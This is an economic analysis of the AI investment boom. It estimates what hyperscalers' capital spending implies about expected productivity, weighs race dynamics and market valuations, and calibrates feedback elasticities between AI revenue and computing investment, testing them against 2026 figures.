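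AI-positive companies added about 11 percentage points to investment growth in 2025. The largest 1% of companies by assets supplied 10 of those points, mostly through Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Kalyani and Li added up each group's investment before calculating its growth, so the biggest spenders dominate the result. For example, if a group invests $400 billion, and four members raise their spending from $250 billion to $375 billion while hundreds of others change nothing, the group's investment rises about 31%. The 25-point gap therefore mostly reflects the hyperscaler boom and is weak evidence on whether optimistic companies in general invest more. Apple also counts as AI-positive, but it kept its capex low.

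The number of sentences about AI on earnings calls rose more than fivefold in the year after ChatGPT's release. *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* classes more than 30% of them as optimistic and 10% as pessimistic. But *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found no similar rise in capital and R&D spending.

The two results are compatible. *AI Hype or Reality?* used investment figures from annual filings and came out in October 2024, so its latest full-year data must have been mostly for 2023. Kalyani, who worked on both studies, also finds with Li that AI-positive companies' investment grew more slowly than other companies' in 2023. Allwork.Space's *AI May Be Erasing the Value of Its Own Productivity Gains* (2026) reports that the missing correlation has since appeared and strengthened. For listed companies as a group, then,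 talk about AI preceded the investment by about a year.

That order suggests expectations played a part, but positive words may be about current demand rather than the future. In October 2025 Alphabet told investors it was investing aggressively "due to the demand we're experiencing from cloud customers" and because of opportunities for growth. Amazon also said it was investing to support demand. A company whose AI sales are already rising will sound positive and build more, so sentiment and investment would rise together even if nobody was forecasting later years. Spending can also lead to positive talk, since a chief executive who has just committed $100 billion to data centres has good reason to sound confident about them.

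Companies that use AI mostly talk about the productivity gains they expect from it. St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to sort about 911,000 sentences on productivity from earnings calls. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of the others. The sample includes companies that sell AI, but far more that buy it. The demand that hyperscalers cite therefore depends partly on their customers' expectations. If the gains don't arrive and customers cut back, even a hyperscaler that built only for existing demand will have too many data centres.

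### Working backwards from the spending

Wachter and Wachter ignore what executives say and ask what they must believe for their spending to be worthwhile. Economists call this approach revealed preference. In the model, a company with capital K and productivity z produces output of z^(1−α)K^α, where α is capital's share of income, set at one third. It adds capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and investors' required return:

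α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

The required return r is 15% a year and depreciation δ is 25%, so the last dollar of capital must bring in 40 cents a year. The right-hand side of the equation is fixed, so z/K must stay the same when productivity changes. Desired capital is therefore proportional to productivity, and a company that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much capital.

Wachter and Wachter estimate the companies' starting capital by assuming that the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the starting capital was $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion.

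Now suppose productivity rises by a factor m. The companies expand their capital from $620 billion to $620 billion × m in the first year, while also replacing a quarter of the old stock. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending over the four years is

620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m]

Setting this equal to $2,452 billion, the total for 2024 to 2027, gives

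m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The companies would then want about $1.67 trillion of capital. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter stressed that the 2.7 figure applies only to AI capital. The same jump adds only about 5% to American GDP by 2030 because the AI sector starts so small.

### How much of the optimism rests on forecasts

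Three quarters of the $2,452 billion is forecast spending. The $755 billion for 2026 comes mainly from the companies' guidance and now looks slightly low. The $1,090 billion for 2027 is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, because no company had published a figure for that year.

The companies spent $607 billion in 2024 and 2025. An original calculation applies the same method to those two years alone. There is only one later year of replacement instead of three, so the divisor falls from 1.75 to 1.25:

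m = (607/620 + 0.75) / 1.25 ≈ 1.4

The last column of the table drops the assumption that companies expand all at once. It adds each year's spending to the stock and subtracts a quarter of the existing stock for depreciation.

| Spending counted | Total, $ billions | Implied rise in productivity | Rise in capital, built up year by year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 607 | 1.4× | 1.5× |
| 2024–26 | 1,362 | 2.0× | 2.3× |
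| 2024–27 | 2,452 | 2.7× | 3.5× |

Much of the optimism that Wachter and Wachter infer therefore comes from spending that had not happened by the end of 2025. Even so, 1.4 probably underestimates what the companies believed at the time. Data centres take years to build, and the companies may have been only partway to a much larger target. Their 2026 guidance, which most gave within weeks of the year's end, suggests that they were.

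The estimate for 2027 also depends on the AI labs. For Amazon, Wachter and Wachter rely partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. To the extent that Amazon is building to fill those orders, its 2027 spending reflects the labs' optimism as well as Amazon's.

Depreciation makes a moderate difference. Assuming longer-lived buildings and an average depreciation rate of 15% lowers Wachter and Wachter's figure from 2.7 to 2.2, and the two-year figure from 1.4 to about 1.25.

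The baseline matters much more. If only a fifth of the 2022 spending was for AI, and the rest would have stayed constant, the two-year figure rises from 1.4 to 2.9. As with the spending elasticity, this changes only the percentage, because the extra capital the companies wanted is $238 billion in both cases.

At 40 cents per dollar, $238 billion of extra capital has to earn about $95 billion a year after running costs. End customers paid only about $60 billion for AI in 2025, before running costs, so the companies needed sales to grow a lot. By June 2026 customers were paying at an annual rate of about $175 billion, though the labs and smaller data-centre owners kept some of that. The spending through 2025 therefore no longer looks like a wild bet. The capital implied by the forecasts through 2027 would have to earn about $420 billion a year, which is much harder, although better advertising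 could supply part of it.

Companies may also build for a jump in productivity that has not happened yet. If they see a probability p that productivity will rise 2.7-fold next year, the model multiplies their desired capital today by

[1 + p(2.7^(2/3) − 1)]^(3/2)

If companies see a 50% chance of a large gain from AI next year, their desired capital immediately rises 78%. A 40% rise requires a chance of only about one in four. The spending of 2024 and 2025 is therefore consistent with companies that had seen no gain from AI so far and thought a large one was unlikely in the following year.

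Such spending could stop abruptly. If the companies gave up that one-in-four hope, their desired capital would fall from about $857 billion to $620 billion. After a year of depreciation, their existing capital would be $643 billion, still above the desired level, so in the model they would buy nothing for a year, even with AI sales unchanged. In practice, contracts and half-finished buildings would make the drop in spending less severe.

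### What share prices add

Tobin's q is the ratio of a company's market value, which reflects investors' expectations, to the cost of replacing its capital. When q is 1.5, building is attractive because a dollar spent on new capital seems to create $1.50 of market value.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, uses a simple rule for how investment responds:

growth rate of capital = ψ ln q − δ

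Here δ is depreciation again, and ψ measures how strongly companies respond to valuations. With invented values of 0.5 for ψ and 10% for δ, capital stays constant when q is about 1.22. If q rises to 1.5, capital grows about 10% a year, and if q falls to 1.1, it shrinks about 5% a year. AI revenue isn't in the rule, so it affects investment only by changing what investors will pay for the company. A forecast that moves share prices could therefore affect investment more than a year of sales.

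Measuring q for AI is much harder. By Econbrowser's measure, q for American nonfinancial companies was close to 2 in mid-2025, compared with about 1.5 at the peak of the dot-com boom. But software, research and other intangible assets add to companies' value and aren't counted in the replacement cost of their physical capital. Adjusting for these assets lowers the 2025 figure to 1.35, below an adjusted 1.54 for early 2000. Econbrowser doesn't put much trust in the adjustment, which does little more than remove a steady upward trend.

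Average q also differs from marginal q. Average q reflects the value of everything a company already owns, while the decision to build depends on marginal q, which reflects the value the next data centre would add. If investors value a search company at $2 trillion and its equipment would cost $200 billion to replace, its average q is 10, mostly because of its hold on advertising. If its next $10 billion data centre would add $10 billion to its value, its marginal q is only 1. The two measures are equal under conditions that include perfect competition, which is a poor description of the hyperscalers' markets. A high average q at Alphabet or Microsoft is therefore weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

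Companies don't always do what investors want. Alphabet's shares fell in response to its original 2025 capex plan, but the company later raised the plan.

Caballero focuses more on the effects of expectations than on measuring them. In his model, high valuations can be both justified and fragile. Normally each additional machine earns less than the last, because there are a limited number of workers to use them. AI can do some of the workers' tasks, so adding it is partly like adding workers, and for a while the return on capital stops falling. Income also shifts towards the owners of capital, who save a larger share as they get richer. More saving lowers the return that investors require, which supports high share prices.

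The economy can then settle with little capital and no AI, or with a lot of capital and AI in wide use. If investors become optimistic, q jumps, companies build, and the wealth this creates eventually justifies the prices investors paid. If investors lose confidence partway, q drops, building stops, and the economy returns to where it started, which proves the pessimists right too. Valuations are justified because the investment they encourage can bear them out, but they are fragile because investors have to stay confident until it does.

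This makes it harder to infer productivity from spending. For Wachter and Wachter, a surge in investment means that companies think the technology has improved. In Caballero's model, investment can surge because beliefs change, even though the technology stays the same. The model works only if the costs of expanding quickly fall in a middle range. If they are too low, q never rises enough to sustain the boom, and if they are too high, building fast would require implausibly high valuations. Caballero calls this "a possibility argument" and doesn't claim that it explains current share prices.

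### If managers are mistaken

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method identifies managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers would pay for. Windfall Trust's newsletter *Brief #13* likewise notes that the beliefs that would make firms' AI spending rational aren't necessarily true.

Mistaken beliefs about AI can explain the boom as well as correct ones, though. Even if every manager is wrong, the estimates of 1.4 and 2.7 could still describe what they expected when they spent the money. Their error would affect spending later, when disappointing sales led them to cut back.

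It is a bigger problem if managers weren't weighing returns at all. An audience member on the Capitol Forum call asked whether the paper simply assumes that the investments are rational, and Jessica Wachter agreed that it does. She argued that the largest companies "actually do not do a terrible job" of allocating capital, and that those that do it badly eventually shrink or go bankrupt. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, replied that the technology companies had grown largely by buying competitors, and that Meta's own big projects, such as the metaverse, had mostly failed. Neither record is a very good guide here, since none of these companies had made an investment of this kind and size before.

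Wachter and Wachter also argue that managers can err in the other direction. Cautious managers, or ones attached to the status quo, may invest less than their beliefs warrant, in which case the estimate of 2.7 is too low. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that the error could go either way. They add that their figures look conservative next to forecasts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. This comparison is much less persuasive, because both men run companies that use such forecasts to raise money.

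On the call, Wachter pointed out that the surplus fibre eventually became useful. AI equipment may not last long enough for that. At the 25% annual depreciation rate in her model, less than a third of today's capital would remain after four years, so a company that was right about AI but invested four years too early would still lose most of its investment.

### If companies are racing

Rivalry is a more serious problem for the inference, because it can raise spending without anyone becoming more optimistic about AI. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether the industry might have built too much by the following year. Chief executive Sundar Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said that if Alphabet built too much, it could use the equipment across its other businesses.

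This reasoning requires little optimism, as an invented example shows. A company is considering a $10 billion data centre. If AI takes off, not building leaves the company $50 billion worse off than building, because customers leave for a rival. If AI disappoints, the company can reuse most of the equipment and wastes only $4 billion by building. Building is worthwhile if the chance that AI takes off is above 4/54, or about 7%. Even if the company could reuse nothing, the threshold would be only about 17%. The company could therefore build while thinking success unlikely, so its spending alone would not show that it was confident about AI.

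*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* adds that defensive spending can still destroy value. A data centre that keeps customers from leaving may be better than none, yet bring in no new cash and earn a poor return.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. In the model, each company's spending improves its own chances partly by reducing its rivals', and the company ignores the harm to them.

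A textbook contest, simpler than the one in the paper, shows the effect. Suppose companies compete for a market worth $500 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two companies would each spend $125 billion, or $250 billion in total. Five would each spend $80 billion, or $400 billion in total. Spending is 60% higher with five companies, even though everyone has the same correct belief about the market in both cases. The five expect a combined profit of $100 billion. If the market turned out to be worth $350 billion, they would lose $50 billion instead. Fortune (2026) describes a similar result in the BIS's annual report, in which competition raises capex while the sector's total payoff net of costs falls and could turn negative.

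Rungcharoenkitkul calibrates his model to company accounts and disclosed deals. He finds that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to price. Dividing all the spending from 2024 to 2027 by 1.5 lowers Wachter and Wachter's figure from 2.7 to 1.9, and dividing by three lowers it to about 1.2. This adjustment is crude because it combines two models and treats ordinary spending as part of the race. Still, a race of the size he estimates could account for a large part of the apparent optimism. He doesn't think a race explains all the spending. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes him as writing that demand for AI services "is clearly vast" and could justify a substantial expansion.

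Wachter and Wachter respond to this objection by treating each company as though it expected to be the only survivor, assuming no strategic behaviour, and repeating the calculation for each one. The middle column below is an original calculation using the same method.

| Implied rise in productivity | Spending in 2024–25 | Spending in 2024–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.3× | 2.0× |
| Meta | 1.3× | 2.5× |
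| Alphabet | 1.5× | 3.1× |
| Microsoft | 1.5× | 3.6× |
| Oracle | 1.7× | 6.1× |
| **All five** | **1.4×** | **2.7×** |

They conclude that the implied jump is high even for individual companies. But this has to be true on average, because the formula is linear and the five results, weighted by each company's starting capital, average out to the total. The calculation also changes what "productivity" means. A company that expects to be the sole survivor expects to take its rivals' customers, so its figure includes sales that the others are also counting on, and the five expectations can't all be right. The reply also doesn't address Pichai's argument, because a company may build to protect its existing business without expecting to win anything.

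Wachter and Wachter note that market power could also reduce spending. A monopolist restricts supply to keep prices high, so companies trying to preserve their dominance would build less than their beliefs about AI justify. That may happen eventually, but it doesn't fit 2024 and 2025 very well, because customers were waiting for computing capacity and all five companies were expanding as fast as they could.

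Economists also disagree about whether a race leads to too much investment. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that, holding companies' strategies fixed, developers racing to build better models invest too little. The prospect of taking customers from rivals encourages them to overinvest, but they don't capture all the benefit their users get, which discourages investment. "Too little" here means less than would be best for society, so a company could still invest more than its own forecast of AI sales would justify.

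The hyperscalers' spending is fairly consistent with a race, because the four largest raised capex by similar multiples despite selling very different amounts of AI. Shared optimism could produce the same pattern, since executives at all four were watching the same technology improve. Optimism is also hard to separate in principle from the fear of falling behind, because a company has that fear only if it thinks AI may be valuable.

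## Choosing a feedback strength for economic models

A model in which AI revenue pays for more computing needs one number for how strongly investment responds to revenue and another for how strongly revenue responds to computing. Data from the boom years don't determine either number, but they make some values hard to defend. The product of the two is probably somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8. If it is 0.1, a lasting 10% gain in demand eventually raises revenue by 11%. If it is 0.8, the same gain raises revenue by 61%. The simulations, fits and tests below are original calculations unless a source is given.

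### Rules for setting investment

The simplest rule projects capex from its past growth, without using revenue. Epoch AI extended the growth of hyperscaler capex since GPT-4, about 70% a year, and got $770 billion for 2026. A rule like this can forecast well, but a modeller can't use it to estimate how capex would change if AI sales disappointed.

Other models reinvest a share of output or revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, rather than estimates, an elasticity of 1, so 10% more output brings 10% more investment in computing and data. This matters for the paper's main question, whether AI progress could speed up without growth in outside inputs. In the model, it does if the feedback loops have a combined strength above 1. The paper's rough calibration gives the research loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms, a strength of 9/15, or 0.6. The loops that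 run through spending would have to supply the other 0.4. An elasticity of 0.5 would halve every spending term in the paper's condition, so the remaining links in those loops would have to be twice as strong to compensate.

The third approach has investors look ahead and choose the best plan. Epoch AI's GATE is the most developed example.

### GATE's planner

GATE has no companies. An imaginary planner runs the world economy and divides its output among consumption, AI hardware, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital. *GATE* has the planner choose the whole future path at once, to maximize

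∫ e^(−ρt) u(c) dt, with u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year, less population growth). The parameter η, set at 1.45, controls how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The planner decides how much to spend on chips by weighing lower consumption today against higher consumption later, when AI has automated more work, and does not take AI revenue into account.

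Expanding quickly is expensive in GATE. With the default settings, adding a fraction x of the existing computing stock in a year costs ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1)/8 times the list price of that stock. Replacing the 30% that wears out each year costs 2.3 times the list price of the new machines, and adding as much computing as already exists costs ten times the list price. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing is growing 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, GATE's formula gives a price of about 21 times list, which is more than anyone has been paying, even with Nvidia's margins.

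Epoch AI set the starting level of compute investment at $200 billion a year, because large AI firms were spending about $50 billion a quarter in 2024. It based the starting price of computing on Nvidia's H100 chip, and assumed that AI could already automate about 10% of tasks, partly to match computing's share of world output. These choices set the model's starting point and are not based on evidence of how investment responds to sales.

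The planner departs from the starting level immediately. In the default run it puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, according to *GATE*'s launch announcement. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives an optimal figure of $25 trillion for 2025. The five hyperscalers' AI capex that year was about $260 billion on the central estimate, so the model's figure was nearly 100 times too high. Even their total capex, which includes spending on things like warehouses, was less than a fiftieth of the planner's figure.

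Slow or costly construction can't be what GATE leaves out, since the model already exaggerates those costs. Its planner spends so much because full automation would let AI do the work for which people worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho tried making the planner less sure that full automation is possible and having it account for only part of the benefit of research. Together these changes cut the share of output it initially spends from 24% to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations, including future regulation, taxes on AI profits and investors' dislike of the unfamiliar, but admit that they can't identify the main one.

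The GATE paper also takes the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That seems a stretch. Investment is one of the few GATE outputs that anyone can already check, and an error this large suggests that the model leaves out whatever limits investment. A hyperscaler has lenders, rivals and shareholders, and it can't collect most of the benefit its customers get. GATE does correctly predict that investment comes well before revenue. It is better suited to estimating how much AI investment might be worth to society than to forecasting what companies will spend.

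### The simplest loop

Let I be yearly AI investment, R AI revenue and K the stock of computing, all in dollars. The two responses are

I = aR^b and R = cK^g

where b is the spending elasticity, g is the percentage rise in revenue from 1% more computing, and a and c set the scale. If machines wear out at rate δ, the stock changes by ac^b K^(bg) − δK a year. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

growth of K = ac^b K^(bg−1) − δ

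If bg is below 1, the exponent is negative, so growth slows as the stock gets bigger, until investment only replaces worn-out machines. At exactly 1, K drops out and growth is constant. Above 1, a stock large enough for investment to outpace wear grows faster as it gets bigger, while a smaller stock shrinks toward zero.

The runs below start in 2025, with revenue of $60 billion and AI capex of $260 billion. Earlier capex, less 25% depreciation a year, leaves a capital stock of about $132 billion at the start of 2025. All three runs set g at 1 and base each year's revenue on the stock at the start of that year.

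| $ billions | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, b = 0.5 | 60 | 164 | 319 | 512 | 962 |
| Revenue, b = 0.75 | 60 | 164 | 374 | 749 | 2,240 |
| Revenue, b = 1.0 | 60 | 164 | 446 | 1,217 | 9,050 |
| AI capex, b = 0.5 | 260 | 429 | 599 | 760 | 1,040 |
| AI capex, b = 0.75 | 260 | 552 | 1,030 | 1,730 | 3,920 |
| AI capex, b = 1.0 | 260 | 709 | 1,930 | 5,270 | 39,200 |

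By 2030, revenue is nine times higher with b at 1.0 than at 0.5, and capex is 38 times higher. With b at 1.0, AI capex ends above a third of today's world output. This is absurd, but it follows from a constant reinvestment share and 2025's growth rate as the starting point. With b at 0.5, revenue is still growing 32% a year in 2030 and would eventually level off at about $3.8 trillion.

The bottom path also ends close to what analysts expect for 2030. Adding the $148 billion baseline to its AI capex gives $1.19 trillion, and Vanguard shows a consensus forecast of $1.2 trillion. Unlike the bottom path, though, analysts expect spending to reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then barely change. Their forecasts have been too low in every recent year.

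### What the measured values pick up

The measured b would be well above zero even if sales had no effect on spending, because both were growing fast. Shared optimism and shortages of computing can also raise it. Noise in the revenue estimates tends to lower it, as does spending that arrives a year or two after the sales that prompted it. On balance, the two-year range of 0.67 to 0.90 for AI capex is probably closer to an upper bound on the causal response than to an estimate of it.

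The other parameter, g, is just as hard to estimate. From 2024 to 2025 the average stock of computing grew 3.2-fold and revenue grew 3.3-fold, so g is about 1.04. Using the stock at the start of each year gives 0.67, and using the stock at the end gives 1.20. The estimate also depends on the unit of computing. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If revenue grew a little over threefold in the same period, g is about 0.8 when measured by agent capacity and 1.2 when measured by raw computing capacity.

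Much of that revenue growth would have happened with fewer machines. In early 2026 Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled while its compute spending rose about 15%. Attributing all of that growth to compute would give a g of around 6, which can't be right. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They also distinguish progress (better models) from diffusion (more people using existing models), and expect that revenue would keep growing for a while from diffusion alone if progress stopped.

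If better algorithms and wider adoption would have raised 2025 revenue by half with no new computing, g falls from 1.04 to 0.69. If they would have doubled it, g falls to 0.44. However, subtracting all algorithmic progress makes g too low, because labs use new machines to run the experiments that produce better algorithms.

A modeller who lowers g for this reason has to put the missing growth back somewhere. The natural way is to let c grow at its own rate, n, for algorithms and adoption. In steady growth, investment and the stock then grow at the same rate γ, with γ = b(n + gγ), and revenue grows at

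n / (1 − bg)

So a loop with bg below 1 no longer stalls. It multiplies growth from other sources by 1.7 when bg is 0.4, by 5 when bg is 0.8 and by 10 when bg is 0.9. An error in bg therefore changes the result far more when bg is near 1 than when it is near zero.

### Why one burst of good news doesn't fit

Economists usually slow investment in their models with adjustment costs, which make fast expansion disproportionately expensive. Wachter and Wachter remark that the standard quadratic version predicts decelerating investment after a single shock, whatever the speed of adjustment, "whereas the data show acceleration". Investment decelerates in the model because the gap between the capital a company has and the capital it wants is widest right after the shock, and every purchase narrows it.

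They fall back on a rule in which companies close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year, but use it only from 2029. Applying the rule from 2024 shows how it conflicts with their spending figures. The second row of the table assumes that desired capital jumped once, from $620 billion to the $1.67 trillion their calibration implies. The third row shows the desired capital needed each year for the same rule to produce their spending figures.

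| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, actual then forecast | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Capex after one jump in desired capital | 505 | 475 | 456 | 443 |
| Desired capital needed to fit the first row | 833 | 1,320 | 2,490 | 3,630 |

A model with one AI shock and ordinary adjustment costs therefore can't reproduce the acceleration in spending at any adjustment speed. To fit, the companies' target has to rise by roughly half or more every year. Repeated good news about AI could cause that, as could a feedback loop in which each year's sales raise the next year's target. Construction delays would also help the model fit, since spending on a large project builds up over several years. Wachter and Wachter leave the right form of adjustment costs for AI to future research, pointing to manufacturing lead times and power supply. For now, the acceleration is a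 reason to reject the single-shock model, but it doesn't favour revenue feedback over rising expectations.

### Adding delay, outside money and expectations

**Delay.** If machines start working L years after the company invests, the stock grows by I(t − L) − δK(t). A delay leaves the threshold at bg = 1 but slows the loop a lot. At bg = 1, with settings that give 2.7-fold yearly growth without a delay, a one-year delay cuts growth to 1.7-fold and a two-year delay to 1.4-fold. A model with an added delay therefore needs a new fit for the parameter a to reproduce the boom. A reasonable delay is half a year for chips and two years for large buildings.

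With outside money, investment becomes aR^b + F, where R is AI revenue and F is money from other businesses, lenders and shareholders. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has a version of this, in which companies reinvest a share of their AI profits and raise outside finance at a cost, up to a cap on leverage. With F held fixed, the elasticity of total investment with respect to revenue is b times the share of investment that revenue funds. Even if every dollar customers paid in 2025 had gone into data centres, that share would have been 60/260. If b is 1, the funding channel alone therefore gives an elasticity of at most 0.23. This elasticity rises if revenue grows faster than F.

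F also needs a ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' operating cash flow is growing 23% a year, which would take it to about $910 billion in 2027. On the b = 1.0 path, AI capex would reach $1.93 trillion that year. Operating cash flow and all AI revenue combined would fall nearly $600 billion short of covering it, before any ordinary capex. Spending is already close to the ceiling. Platformonomics reports that free cash flow at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier, and that in the latest quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

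**Expectations.** The modeller replaces current revenue in the investment rule with the revenue companies expect when the machines start running. If companies look two years ahead and expect revenue to grow by a factor of G each year, investment is a(RG²)^b, where R is current revenue. Suppose current revenue doubles, but expected growth drops from threefold to twofold a year. Expected revenue falls from 9 times the old level of current revenue to 8 times, and with b at 0.65, investment falls 7%. A rule based on current revenue can't produce a fall in investment when revenue rises. Caballero's rule accounts for expectations through share prices instead, but the modeller then has to forecast share prices.

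### How the rules did in 2026

None of the fits above used 2026 data, so that year is a fair but short test of them. According to Platformonomics, four hyperscalers had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and their full-year guidance was $720 billion to $740 billion. Adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle brings the full-year total to about $795 billion. The total may come in a little lower, because Meta would have to spend at least $49 billion in the last quarter to reach its guidance, after spending $35 billion in the third. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, not because it wanted less.

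End customers probably paid between $180 billion and $210 billion for AI in 2026. They paid $70 billion in the first half, about $50 billion in the third quarter, based on a market approaching $200 billion a year in August, and $60 billion to $90 billion in the fourth. The fourth-quarter range depends on how much one trusts Azhar's higher estimate for October. The test uses the midpoint of the annual range, $195 billion. It uses $560 billion for AI capex, on the assumption that the central estimate grew as fast as total capex above the baseline.

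| Rule, fitted to data through 2025 | Prediction for 2026, $ billions | Likely outcome, $ billions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex: fixed trend | 770 | 795 | −3% |
| Total capex: same-year revenue, elasticity 0.45 | 761 | 795 | −4% |
| Total capex: previous year's revenue, elasticity 0.28 | 630 | 795 | −21% |
| AI capex: loop with b = 0.5 | 429 | 560 | −23% |
| AI capex: loop with b = 0.75 | 552 | 560 | −1% |
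| AI capex: loop with b = 1.0 | 709 | 560 | +26% |
| AI capex: $4.33 per dollar of same-year revenue | 845 | 560 | +51% |
| AI revenue: loop with g = 1 | 164 | 195 | −16% |

GATE isn't in the table because its default run was already off by trillions in 2025.

The fixed trend was the most accurate of the rules that could have been used to forecast total capex. It was also more accurate than the companies' own January guidance, which totaled a little over $640 billion for the four. But a trend can stop holding, and this one reaches $6.7 trillion in 2030. The rule based on same-year revenue did almost as well, but only because it used actual revenue, which nobody knew in advance.

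The failure of the lagged rule is more informative. Revenue growth slowed from 6.7-fold in 2024 to 3.3-fold in 2025, so a company that based its spending on the previous year's revenue should have slowed its spending growth in 2026. But capex growth rose slightly, from 71% to 77%. This is evidence against past revenue as the main driver, at least with a one-year lag, though two growth rates are weak grounds for rejecting it.

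The success of b = 0.75 was partly luck, because the loop predicted too little revenue and a slightly high b offset the error. With the likely revenue figure, the elasticity of AI capex to revenue for 2026 was 0.65. Anthropic's spending was harder to predict. Its 2025 elasticity of 0.44 implied that its compute spending would triple in the first nine months of 2026, but it grew 4.3-fold.

### A range and a way to test it

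A range of 0.2 to 0.9 is defensible for b, the causal response of AI capex to revenue. The bottom is roughly what the funding channel could produce by itself, and the top applies if revenue caused the entire two-year association. For g, the range is about 0.4 to 1.0. A ceiling of 0.8 for the product bg is already generous. Multiplying the two upper limits gives 0.9, but that would count the same rise in spending and revenue twice, once as revenue causing spending and once as spending causing revenue.

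| bg | Values that produce it | Eventual rise in revenue after a lasting 10% rise in demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | b = 0.2, g = 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.4 | b = 0.65, g = 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.8 | b = 0.9, g = 0.9 | 61% |
| 1.0 | b = 1, g = 1 | No limit |

The last row is worth running as a stress test. The labs' revenue could be read as support for it, since by You and Bye's figures the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual pace of 7.5-fold in 2026. The slowdown in central AI capex growth is evidence against it, with growth of 5.2-fold, 2.3-fold and 2.2-fold in the same three years. A single new product in high demand could also explain the labs' acceleration without any feedback loop.

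Models that run far past 2030 shouldn't hold b constant below 1. At 0.65, capex per dollar of revenue falls from $4.30 to $1.90 once revenue has grown tenfold, and keeps falling. Eventually companies need a fairly stable amount of equipment per dollar of revenue, which means a b of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* may therefore make an assumption that is sensible for the long run but too strong for the next few years. If b rises gradually to 1, the long-run feedback equals g, the parameter with the worse data.

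Each run also has to reproduce 2023 to 2026 before its projections are compared with others, so the rest of the model must be refitted whenever b or g changes. With g at 0.4, algorithms and adoption must account for most of the revenue growth so far, and with g at 0.9 computing accounts for most of it. Both versions fit the past equally well, but their projections differ when something interferes with spending. If lenders held back and the computing stock could grow only 23% a year, in line with cash flow, revenue would still grow about 2.4-fold a year with g at 0.4 but only about 1.6-fold with g at 0.9. A conclusion is worth reporting if it holds in both versions, but one that appears only when bg is 0.8 depends on an assumption that can't be checked against data through 2026.
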